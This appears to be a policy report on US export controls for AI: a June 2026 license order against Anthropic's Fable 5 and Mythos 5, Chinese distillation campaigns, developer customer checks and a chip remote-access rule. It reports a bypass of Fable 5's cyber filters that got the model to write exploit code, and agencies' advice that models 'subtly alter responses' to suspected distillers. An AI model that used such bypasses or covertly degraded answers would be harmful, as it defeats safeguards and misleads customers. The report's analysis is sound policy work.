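Supporters of a common list want the United States and its allies to agree on controls without Russia. Their simplest argument is that a shared list would limit substitution, since Crosignani and colleagues found that allied suppliers gained when US controls hit American ones. A shared list would also save companies from comparing many national lists and give allied governments a say before a change took effect.

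Part of such a list already exists. In September 2024, BIS created a license exception for countries that adopt controls equivalent to its own on items such as quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. In the EU, 27 countries share one text, the 500-series. Governments can keep copying each other's controls without a treaty or a new organization. WorldECR describes parallel controls among like-minded countries as an alternative to expelling Russia. But no government has promised to keep its list identical to the others, and even when two countries list the same machine, one can grant a license for it while the other refuses.

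Allied governments have good reasons to hesitate over anything more binding. The costs would fall unevenly, since a ban on chipmaking tools hurts the Netherlands and Japan far more than Portugal. China can retaliate, as its restrictions on rare earths showed. Some countries lack a suitable legal basis. Malaysia had to use a power meant for controlling weapons of mass destruction. Many export laws were written to stop military use, so they are awkward to use for restricting a commercial product mainly to preserve a technological lead.

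They would also have to trust the US government. Its reversal on the H200 made that harder, and the tiers in the AI Diffusion Rule made it harder for the EU in particular.

A common list would also constrain the United States. Changes would have to wait for the slowest member's procedure, and BIS could no longer tighten a limit immediately without breaking the agreement. An emergency clause could let one member act alone for, say, 90 days while the others decided whether to follow. That would preserve most of the surprise in a real emergency, but allies would gain little if the United States used the clause whenever it changed policy.

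## The June 2026 license order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, allied governments saw an example of American emergency action. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, the private notice that puts one company under a license requirement. On the evening of Friday, June 12, Anthropic shut off its two most capable models for every customer worldwide, three days after releasing them. Lutnick withdrew the requirement after 18 days, but the episode did not settle whether US export law covers the use of a model that runs on someone else's server.

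### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and separate AI filters stopped it from doing many cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems.

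Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's filters, and the finding reached senior officials. The administration says officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. A senior White House official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

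Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and took effect immediately. It required a license to export, reexport or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone but kept its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, available.

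Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on June 15, and talks continued daily. On June 26, Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for organizations listed in an annex and for the foreign employees of both those organizations and Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Fable 5 remained blocked.

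On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), the department could bring the requirement back if Anthropic didn't keep these commitments or if circumstances changed.

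### The legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), lets BIS require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

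Section 744.22 is a poor match for the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the section concerns a defined set of countries, whereas the order applied worldwide, including to civilians in countries such as Norway. Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

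Four House members, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the procedure in Section 4817 (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They understood the law to require consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology. They also asked what criteria it would use to lift the license requirement.

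Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that BIS had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review license applications but do not have to sign off on is-informed letters. The Commerce Department could therefore require a license worldwide on its own authority, but three more departments would have reviewed any company's application for one.

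Under the EAR, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organization incorporated outside the United States. A German engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's San Francisco office therefore lost access, as did customers in Berlin. An American on a business trip to Paris may also have needed a license because the requirement covered every destination, although Anthropic's statement referred only to foreign nationals.

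### Is using a hosted model an export?

If an engineer in Lyon types a question into Fable 5 on a server in Virginia, the exchange counts as an export of the model under Lutnick's order. The order took this position even though BIS had not withdrawn its 2009 and 2014 opinions, under which the answer the engineer receives is not an export of the model.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control: the model's weights, its dangerous answers, and all use of it.

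The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. A 2011 BIS opinion let foreign administrators maintain a cloud provider's servers without a license, but DeButts (2014) notes that it did not cover access to other controlled technology. Anthropic's foreign employees who work with weights could therefore need licenses. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have left Fable 5 running. It might also have shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the filters.

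The argument that a model's answers might be exports relies on the EAR's definition of technology, which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If software for attacking computers is controlled, an answer that explains how to build it might be an export of technology. The 2014 opinion did not rule this out, since it allowed that using hosted software might export technology, and a model can give users knowledge they never had.

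However, this argument applies only to dangerous answers, and most people were asking Fable 5 about other things. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick named the models in his order but did not mention particular answers. He did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help to develop or use.

To defend a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that giving access to a model "releases" its technology. BIS explained in 2016 that a release must reveal the technology and that potential access is not enough. Someone using Fable 5 sees none of its weights, architecture or source code. The government might reply that a foreign developer can train a new model on Fable 5's answers and so extract some of what it learned. Harvard Law Review compares this to reconstructing source code from object code, which a skilled engineer can do with great effort. The EAR nevertheless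 excludes object code from the deemed export rule.

That comparison helps foreigners inside the United States more than the engineer in Lyon, because sending object code abroad is still an export. But Anthropic doesn't send the engineer the model's code in any form.

Congress seems to have thought that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending at the end of June. It is only indirect evidence, because legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia cover some cloud services, but they rest on a different statute, which protects "informational materials".

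Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. It argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the department's statutory authority, which is one of the few claims still available when the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply. A week later, Lutnick withdrew the requirement, leaving little for a court to strike down. Under the published rules, the government's best argument is the one about dangerous answers, but it would justify a much narrower order than Lutnick's.

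### Sorting users by nationality

Anthropic disabled the models for Americans as well because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An internet address shows roughly where a user is and a payment card shows which bank issued it, but neither shows the user's citizenship or immigration status, which the order's restrictions depended on.

Business customers are even harder to sort. The developer sees a company's account, but the requests may come from hundreds of employees or from an automated program. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for models built into sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents, where a foreign employee might use one without logging in to Anthropic. Some of these systems switch automatically to the newest model, so a company could have been using Fable 5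 without choosing it.

Even a good check would have let many people through. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Suppose it had 200 million users, 150 million of them foreign, and a check that wrongly passed 1 percent of the foreigners. That would leave

150 million × 0.01 = 1.5 million people

with access that required a license. A company under threat of criminal penalties has good reason to avoid that risk, although Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

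The June 26 exemption avoided the problem by approving organizations instead of individuals. An approved organization's foreign employees could also use Mythos 5, so nobody had to check their nationality. This works for a few dozen electricity companies or banks, but not for a service offered to the general public.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI, described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The model identified some vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit them. In Anthropic's tests, other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers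 nothing they couldn't already get from a Chinese model.

These tests covered only what the technique had produced so far. Officials may have worried about what else it would unlock, because the model behind Fable 5's filters is the same one that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely as Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed none of the hacking abilities unique to Mythos, and that nobody had found a universal way to bypass the filters.

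Kessler declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told the House committee, and he said the department had evaluated the risks itself. He said its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes such assessments. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved filters and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Strong filters can still have a dangerous gap. Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot judge whether this one justified a worldwide ban.

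Some critics suspected another motive, and the digital rights group EFF saw the order as punishment of one company. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. Two weeks later, however, OpenAI limited the release of its new model at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about more than Anthropic.

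### Allied users lose access

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost both models without warning or contractual remedy. Customers who had bought access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft lost it too, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. Some companies had built the models into automated work, which stopped partway through.

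The damage to most of Fable 5's users was limited because the model had been public for only three days and they could go back to an older one. A customer that rents a model has invested far less in it than a data center owner has invested in chips, so it has less reason to postpone a project until the rules are settled. A bank or hospital may be worse off, because it may have to repeat its safety and regulatory checks before switching models.

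Losing Mythos 5 was more serious because its users were defenders trying to find vulnerabilities before attackers did. Axios reports that the shutdown hindered allies' cyber capabilities. Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions.

The June 26 exemption did little for allied defenders. Anthropic described the approved users as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A Canadian employed by an approved American power company could use Mythos 5 again, but a power company in Canada could not. By June 30 the license requirement was gone, but the government still had influence over who got the model. Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only for a set of US organizations and was still coordinating with the government over its international partners.

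France's president publicly objected that Europe could not depend on models that another country might turn off overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* argues that customers in Europe and Asia are now looking for less erratic suppliers, which may mean Chinese ones. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cautions against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe or any other ally. The order also shut out Americans, which supports his view. But a hospital in Warsaw loses the model whatever the motive, and an accidental cutoff may be harder to plan for, since an ally can't avoid it by staying on good terms with Washington.

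### Preparing for another cutoff

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that allies can no longer assume access to the best American models. The government showed that it could withdraw a hosted model by administrative order, with no published criteria and at first no exceptions for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski expect other administrations to use the power again, because governments tend to reuse tools that have worked. They concede that they are generalizing from one case.

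They compare advanced AI to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington, and Russia and China built their own systems.

The comparison understates what independence in AI would cost. By one estimate, the cost of training a leading model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At those rates, a country that matched the leaders' spending this year and then kept its budget flat would be spending 29 to 42 percent as much as they do next year. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the center of Britain's public AI program, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single leading training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

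Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise most countries not to try to train such models. They recommend securing access to foreign models as far as possible and keeping something to fall back on. Their proposals would have been of very different value in June 2026:

| Proposal | Likely effect in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Open weights stored at home, with enough chips to run them | Essential work continues on a weaker model |
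| Two independent suppliers, preferably in different producing countries | Work continues, unless both suppliers receive the same kind of order |
| Contract terms on notice and transition | Little, because Anthropic had no notice to pass on |
| A government guarantee of access, with advance consultation and exceptions for allies | Security agencies stay connected, if Washington keeps its word |
| Public bodies that can test models | A better idea of which substitute is good enough |

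The stored weights are the most dependable of these, since no foreign government can switch them off. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic computing for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting an open model to a national language would cost less than $10 million. But Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 linked AI chips, and most allies would have to buy those from American companies under American export rules. An ally that stores weights to prepare for a cutoff of models could therefore still lose access to new chips, although it would keep the ones already installed.

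Their advice on suppliers is also awkward for an ally, because they count only the United States and China as producing countries. A supplier outside American jurisdiction would usually be Chinese, and China has since proposed controls of its own. A guarantee from Washington could be better, but Washington might attach conditions. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on working with China in return for cooperation on AI. A guarantee would also have to be harder to cancel than the June 26 exemption, which Lutnick could have changed by sending another letter.

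Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that the United States adopt published criteria and a procedure for restricting a model, along with schemes that preserve access for allied security agencies and infrastructure operators when the general public loses it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could set such criteria under existing law by placing models above stated technical limits in 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list. Every developer could then see which capabilities worry the government.

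### Does a letter suit an urgent risk?

A letter has advantages when someone discovers a dangerous flaw in a model that is already in use. It can take effect the same day, and officials don't have to publish the flaw, which would teach attackers how to exploit it. They can also undo a letter far more completely than most export decisions, because a developer can switch a hosted model off in an evening and back on later, whereas stolen weights can't be recovered. Lutnick went from a complete ban to no ban in two and a half weeks.

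Speed is a weaker reason for using a letter than it seems, because BIS can also put an ordinary export rule into effect without prior public comment. A letter mainly saves the time needed to define a whole class of models and get other departments to agree. Review by a second department might have been useful here, since that department could have asked whether Anthropic was able to separate foreign users from American ones.

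Officials had good reason to keep the bypass from the public, but Anthropic needed the details to fix it. Anthropic said that the letter did not specify the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible bypass. The letter itself stayed secret for less than a week. Anthropic announced the order the same evening, and Bloomberg published the letter's text on June 16.

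The order was also much broader than the repair. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also refuses more harmless coding requests. An order to block cybersecurity tasks until the new filter was ready would have dealt with the stated danger and left translators and accountants with a working model. But export control law lets the Commerce Department license exports, a power badly suited to ordering repairs. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks both a standard way to evaluate such risks and proportionate remedies for them.

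Even some supporters of regulation objected. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, whose author has backed other attempts at AI oversight, calls export control the "least answerable" instrument the administration had. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to use a transparent process set out in law.

The June letter imposed its license requirement "until further notice". A time limit would preserve most of such a letter's usefulness. For example, the requirement could lapse after two weeks unless the other departments agreed to extend it and BIS published the reasons it could safely disclose. Allied users would then know how long an emergency requirement could last before BIS had to justify it.

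### Reviews since June

On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary government review of advanced models before release. A developer can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who also get it early. The order set an August deadline for a formal process to assess models' cyber capabilities.

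The June letter made it much harder for developers to refuse the executive order's reviews. Kessler told the House committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model whose developer skips the order's procedure, and that the industry now knows this. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) questions how voluntary the reviews are after what happened to Anthropic. To restore access to its models, Anthropic promised the government early access to its most advanced models, staff to help test them and computing power for government research.

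OpenAI went through a government review, though it is not known to have received a letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on June 26, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5. OpenAI called this a short-term step toward a wider release within weeks and said the government's reviews were not sustainable in that form. Other leading developers reportedly accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems. By July, Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* was describing the result as a de facto licensing regime.

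A foreign customer can learn even less about such a review than about a license requirement. It has no application to file and no published criteria to meet, and it may not know that officials have left it off a list. It also can't easily find out whether BIS has sent similar letters to other developers, because BIS does not publish them. The June letter became known quickly because Anthropic had to explain why its models had disappeared. A developer that received a letter before releasing a model could simply leave foreign customers out of the launch.

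## Distillation and customer checks by model developers

One possible defense of the June letter was that a foreign developer could train its own model on Fable 5's answers, a technique called distillation. Distillation requires no export of weights or chips, and no US export rule in force forbids it. American developers have therefore decided for themselves which customers to refuse. For a company in an allied country, these private rules can matter as much as anything BIS publishes and are harder to contest.

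### Training on another model's answers

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gave to each possible output. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the term now also covers simpler methods. A developer can send questions to the teacher and train the student on the answers, along with the teacher's written reasoning if available. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's work.

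AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found many examples of US models being used to train Chinese ones. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

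Training on answers takes little computing power because the student has already learned most of what it knows. Suppose a developer collects 16 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each, or 32 billion tokens, and uses them to train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, which uses 37 billion parameters on each token. That takes

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 32 × 10^9 ≈ 7.1 × 10^21 operations,

about 0.2 percent of V3's original training. At 40 percent of peak speed, 64 H100s could finish in a little over three days. That is far below the 10 percent share at which ECCN 4E091's special rule on model-generated data would have mattered.

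The developer still needs a good student model, and distillation cannot reproduce everything the teacher model can do. Having the teacher grade the student through many rounds of practice also takes far more computing than the example. Anthropic therefore argues that chip controls limit distillation as well as ordinary training.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

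The US government took up the complaint in April. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The legal website Lawfare reported that the State Department sent Beijing a formal protest and that the Chinese Embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander".

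Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, according to a US official quoted by AsiaOne. They made no concrete commitments.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

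The agencies listed the American models that they believed each company had used and the skills it had copied, but they gave no number of accounts and little explanation of how they had identified the companies. They wrote that DeepSeek distilled the models listed for it between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but then their dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which Moonshot could use without an account because OpenAI had published it for anyone to download.

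Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from September, gives more figures:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
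| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of running a reseller through a shell company.

Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, and outsiders can't check the account data behind its accusations. But its figures for Alibaba are consistent with each other. In an earlier letter to lawmakers, it counted 28.8 million exchanges from April 22 to June 5, according to Lawfare. To reach 151 million for May to July, Alibaba would have needed an average of at least 2.2 million exchanges a day after June 5, which is below the daily peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reports.

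### How much of China's progress does it explain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

An article in the defense publication War on the Rocks supports the government's position. It cites a leaderboard on which the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. But the gap would also have shrunk if Chinese engineers had become better at training models.

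Sokhansanj pointed out in July that DeepSeek had one of China's strongest models, although Anthropic had caught it making only 150,000 exchanges, far fewer than MiniMax. Anthropic's September figures weaken this argument because they show DeepSeek making 80 times as many in two weeks. But exchanges from July 2026 can't explain the strength of models DeepSeek released before then.

Kimi K3 is a useful test because both the White House and the three agencies accused Moonshot of training it on Fable 5's answers. Customers could use Fable 5 for only three days in June and then again from July 1. By July 22, K3 was out and the White House had made its accusation, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). Moonshot had less than four weeks of access to Fable 5, which is long enough for a late round of training like the one in the example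 but too short for Fable 5 to account for most of K3's ability. Moonshot may have relied more on older models, and Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign mainly concerns the Opus series.

K3 also did much worse than the leading American models at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, distilling general reasoning made a student model better at hacking and biology, even when the exchanges contained little about either. K3's results suggest that a large gap in hacking ability remains despite this effect. Safeguards may partly explain the gap. Zhipu tried to copy Fable 5's hacking abilities, gave up, and turned to an older Claude model and another company's best model, which it thought had weaker safeguards.

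A better test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with the teacher's answers and one without. Sokhansanj wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study how much distillation contributes before Congress adds new restrictions. If distillation explains most of the progress, chip controls have worked better than they appear to, and customer checks deserve more effort. If it explains little, strict checks would burden allied customers for a small gain in security.

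### Whom developers refuse

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 it announced that it would refuse any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions it doesn't serve. Unlike BIS's similar test for the Entity List, Anthropic's rule doesn't depend on trade talks, but it can exclude companies in allied countries. A Swedish carmaker with a Chinese majority owner would lose access even if all its engineers were Swedish and BIS had no objection.

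In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organizations that wanted API access to its most advanced models to verify themselves with an official ID from a supported country. One person's ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, which made it harder to open many accounts. Anthropic can demand identification when it sees signs of resale or of use from countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and it bans accounts that fail the check. It has also tightened verification in programs for students, security researchers and startups because fraudsters often exploited them.

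Developers can also restrict their best models to a few approved customers. Anthropic had not opened Mythos 5 or its predecessor to the public, and it saw no attempts to distill either model. Restricting access has been the most effective check so far, but it also keeps out most legitimate customers.

Companies that evade the checks usually go through resellers that control many accounts under false names. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned one, another replaced it. Limits on each account don't help much. The 28.8 million exchanges reported in Anthropic's letter came from more than 25,000 accounts over 45 days, or about 26 per account per day, a number an ordinary office worker could reach. A developer therefore has to find a pattern among thousands of small accounts, which is harder than a cloud provider's task of questioning the few customers that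 rent thousands of chips.

Checking the account holder may not reveal the real user. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and shown those customers Claude's answers. One of the customers was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. Most of the accounts Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, so stricter checks on customers there will mostly inconvenience honest ones.

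### When a developer refuses the wrong customer

Under the proposed rule for cloud providers, the Commerce Department would set common minimum duties after public comment, and it would have to publish its reasons before barring a country or a particular foreign person. A model developer can write its own rules and change them when it likes. Anthropic has let owners of banned accounts appeal, but it decides the appeals itself. A customer might sue for breach of contract, but the developer usually wrote the contract.

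A company that one cloud provider turns away can often rent similar chips from another. But if Anthropic refuses a company, no other supplier can lawfully sell it Claude. That company can still try another American developer, which may have similar rules, or use an open Chinese model.

Developers have a good reason not to explain refusals, because a fraudster would learn what to change. The three agencies went further and advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. That could spoil a stolen training set without alerting the thief. But a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without being told, so it could hardly appeal. Developers could reduce this risk by verifying established companies in advance and promising them unaltered answers and a human review before any cutoff.

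### What US law covers now

US law does not forbid distillation, and American companies use it too. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) reports that prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, but only by contract.

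Sokhansanj finds most other legal claims weak. A distiller doesn't copy the model's code, and the developer has no copyright in machine-written answers. Trade secret law protects only information its owner keeps secret, and ordinary answers go to anyone with an account. Sokhansanj accepted that the trade secret case would be different if distillers obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but in July saw no evidence that they had. Two months later, Anthropic reported that several of the companies had obtained it. If Anthropic can prove that, its trade secret claim is much stronger.

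The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is more promising. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the law concerns whether people may enter part of a computer system, not why they do so. Breaking the terms of service therefore generally doesn't violate the law, but using a false identity to return after a ban might. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) expresses doubt that existing laws are adequate against a coordinated, state-backed campaign.

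Under the reasoning of the 2014 advisory opinion, ordinary distillation doesn't export the model. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends that the government consider adding offenders to the Entity List, which BIS can do under existing law. But if using a hosted model isn't an export, listing a company doesn't stop it from using Claude. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025, and Anthropic says Zhipu was still distilling its models in the summer of 2026.

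### Bills that would bring in export controls

Two bills would tie distillation to the Entity List. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) by 43 votes to 0. The U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026) followed in August.

| | House bill as introduced | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
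| Who identifies offenders | State Department, with other agencies | Commerce Department, through BIS, with other agencies |
| Entity List | A committee of agencies votes on adding them | BIS must add them |
| Blocking their property | The President may | The President must |
| Companies they own 50 percent or more | Included in the vote | Added as well |

The Senate bill would let the President waive either penalty by certifying to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest. Companies could therefore predict the penalty from the text, but not whether the President would waive it in the next round of trade talks. A more modest bipartisan proposal from October would have the government develop guidance on distillation, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

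Both Entity List bills use nearly the same definition of a "model extraction attack", which includes getting around access controls, using false credentials, and breaking a developer's terms against training other models on its answers. Both apply to any foreign person who carries out such an attack, not only to companies from China or Russia. Suppose a university laboratory in France, acting under its own name, trains a model on Claude's answers, and Anthropic's terms forbid this because the model competes with Claude. If US officials identified the laboratory as an offender, the Senate bill would require BIS to put it on the Entity List unless the President granted a waiver. The laboratory could not learn what it was allowed to do from the statute alone, so it would have to read each developer's terms and keep checking them for changes.

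## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

A Chinese developer that distills American models still needs chips to train its own. Until November 2026, it could usually rent them in another country without anyone needing a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended much of this license-free access on November 19 with an interim final rule, which also requires licenses for many chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries.

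### The rental market and Megaspeed

There seems to be no reliable public total for how much American computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. Rental contracts are private, and foreign data centers had no general duty to tell the U.S. government who their customers were. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave no figure when it announced the rule.

The dealings of Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore, give some idea of the possible scale. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that an associate of the company helped broker $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. If each H100-class chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips, about 400 times the number at which the new control begins. How many chips Chinese companies used is unknown.

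*US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing some chips on to China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a separate suspicion that the company sold Chinese customers remote access. Sending such chips to China without a license has been illegal since 2022, but renting them out from Malaysia was generally not illegal under the reasoning of the 2009 opinion on cloud computing. A Chinese developer could get much the same computing power either way.

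BIS had been considering a control on rented computing since October 2023. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, published shortly before the rule's release, suggested that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

### Earlier guidance and a bill in Congress

BIS took a smaller step in May 2025, when it issued guidance on training AI models for Chinese companies. It warned exporters that they might need a license if they knew that a foreign data center would use their chips to train a model for a company headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, and that the model was meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covered data centers that used chips they already had for such training. But data center operators seldom know what a customer will do with a finished model, so the guidance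 had little effect on ordinary commercial training.

Chips that a Chinese company bought for its own data centers abroad were already under a stricter rule. BIS has required licenses for these chips since November 2023, wherever they are going, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. When BIS then announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement had lapsed too.

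The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) took a year to clarify, in guidance dated May 31, 2026, that the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule and still applied. Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items* adds that the same is true of a category of less powerful chips that the guidance did not mention.

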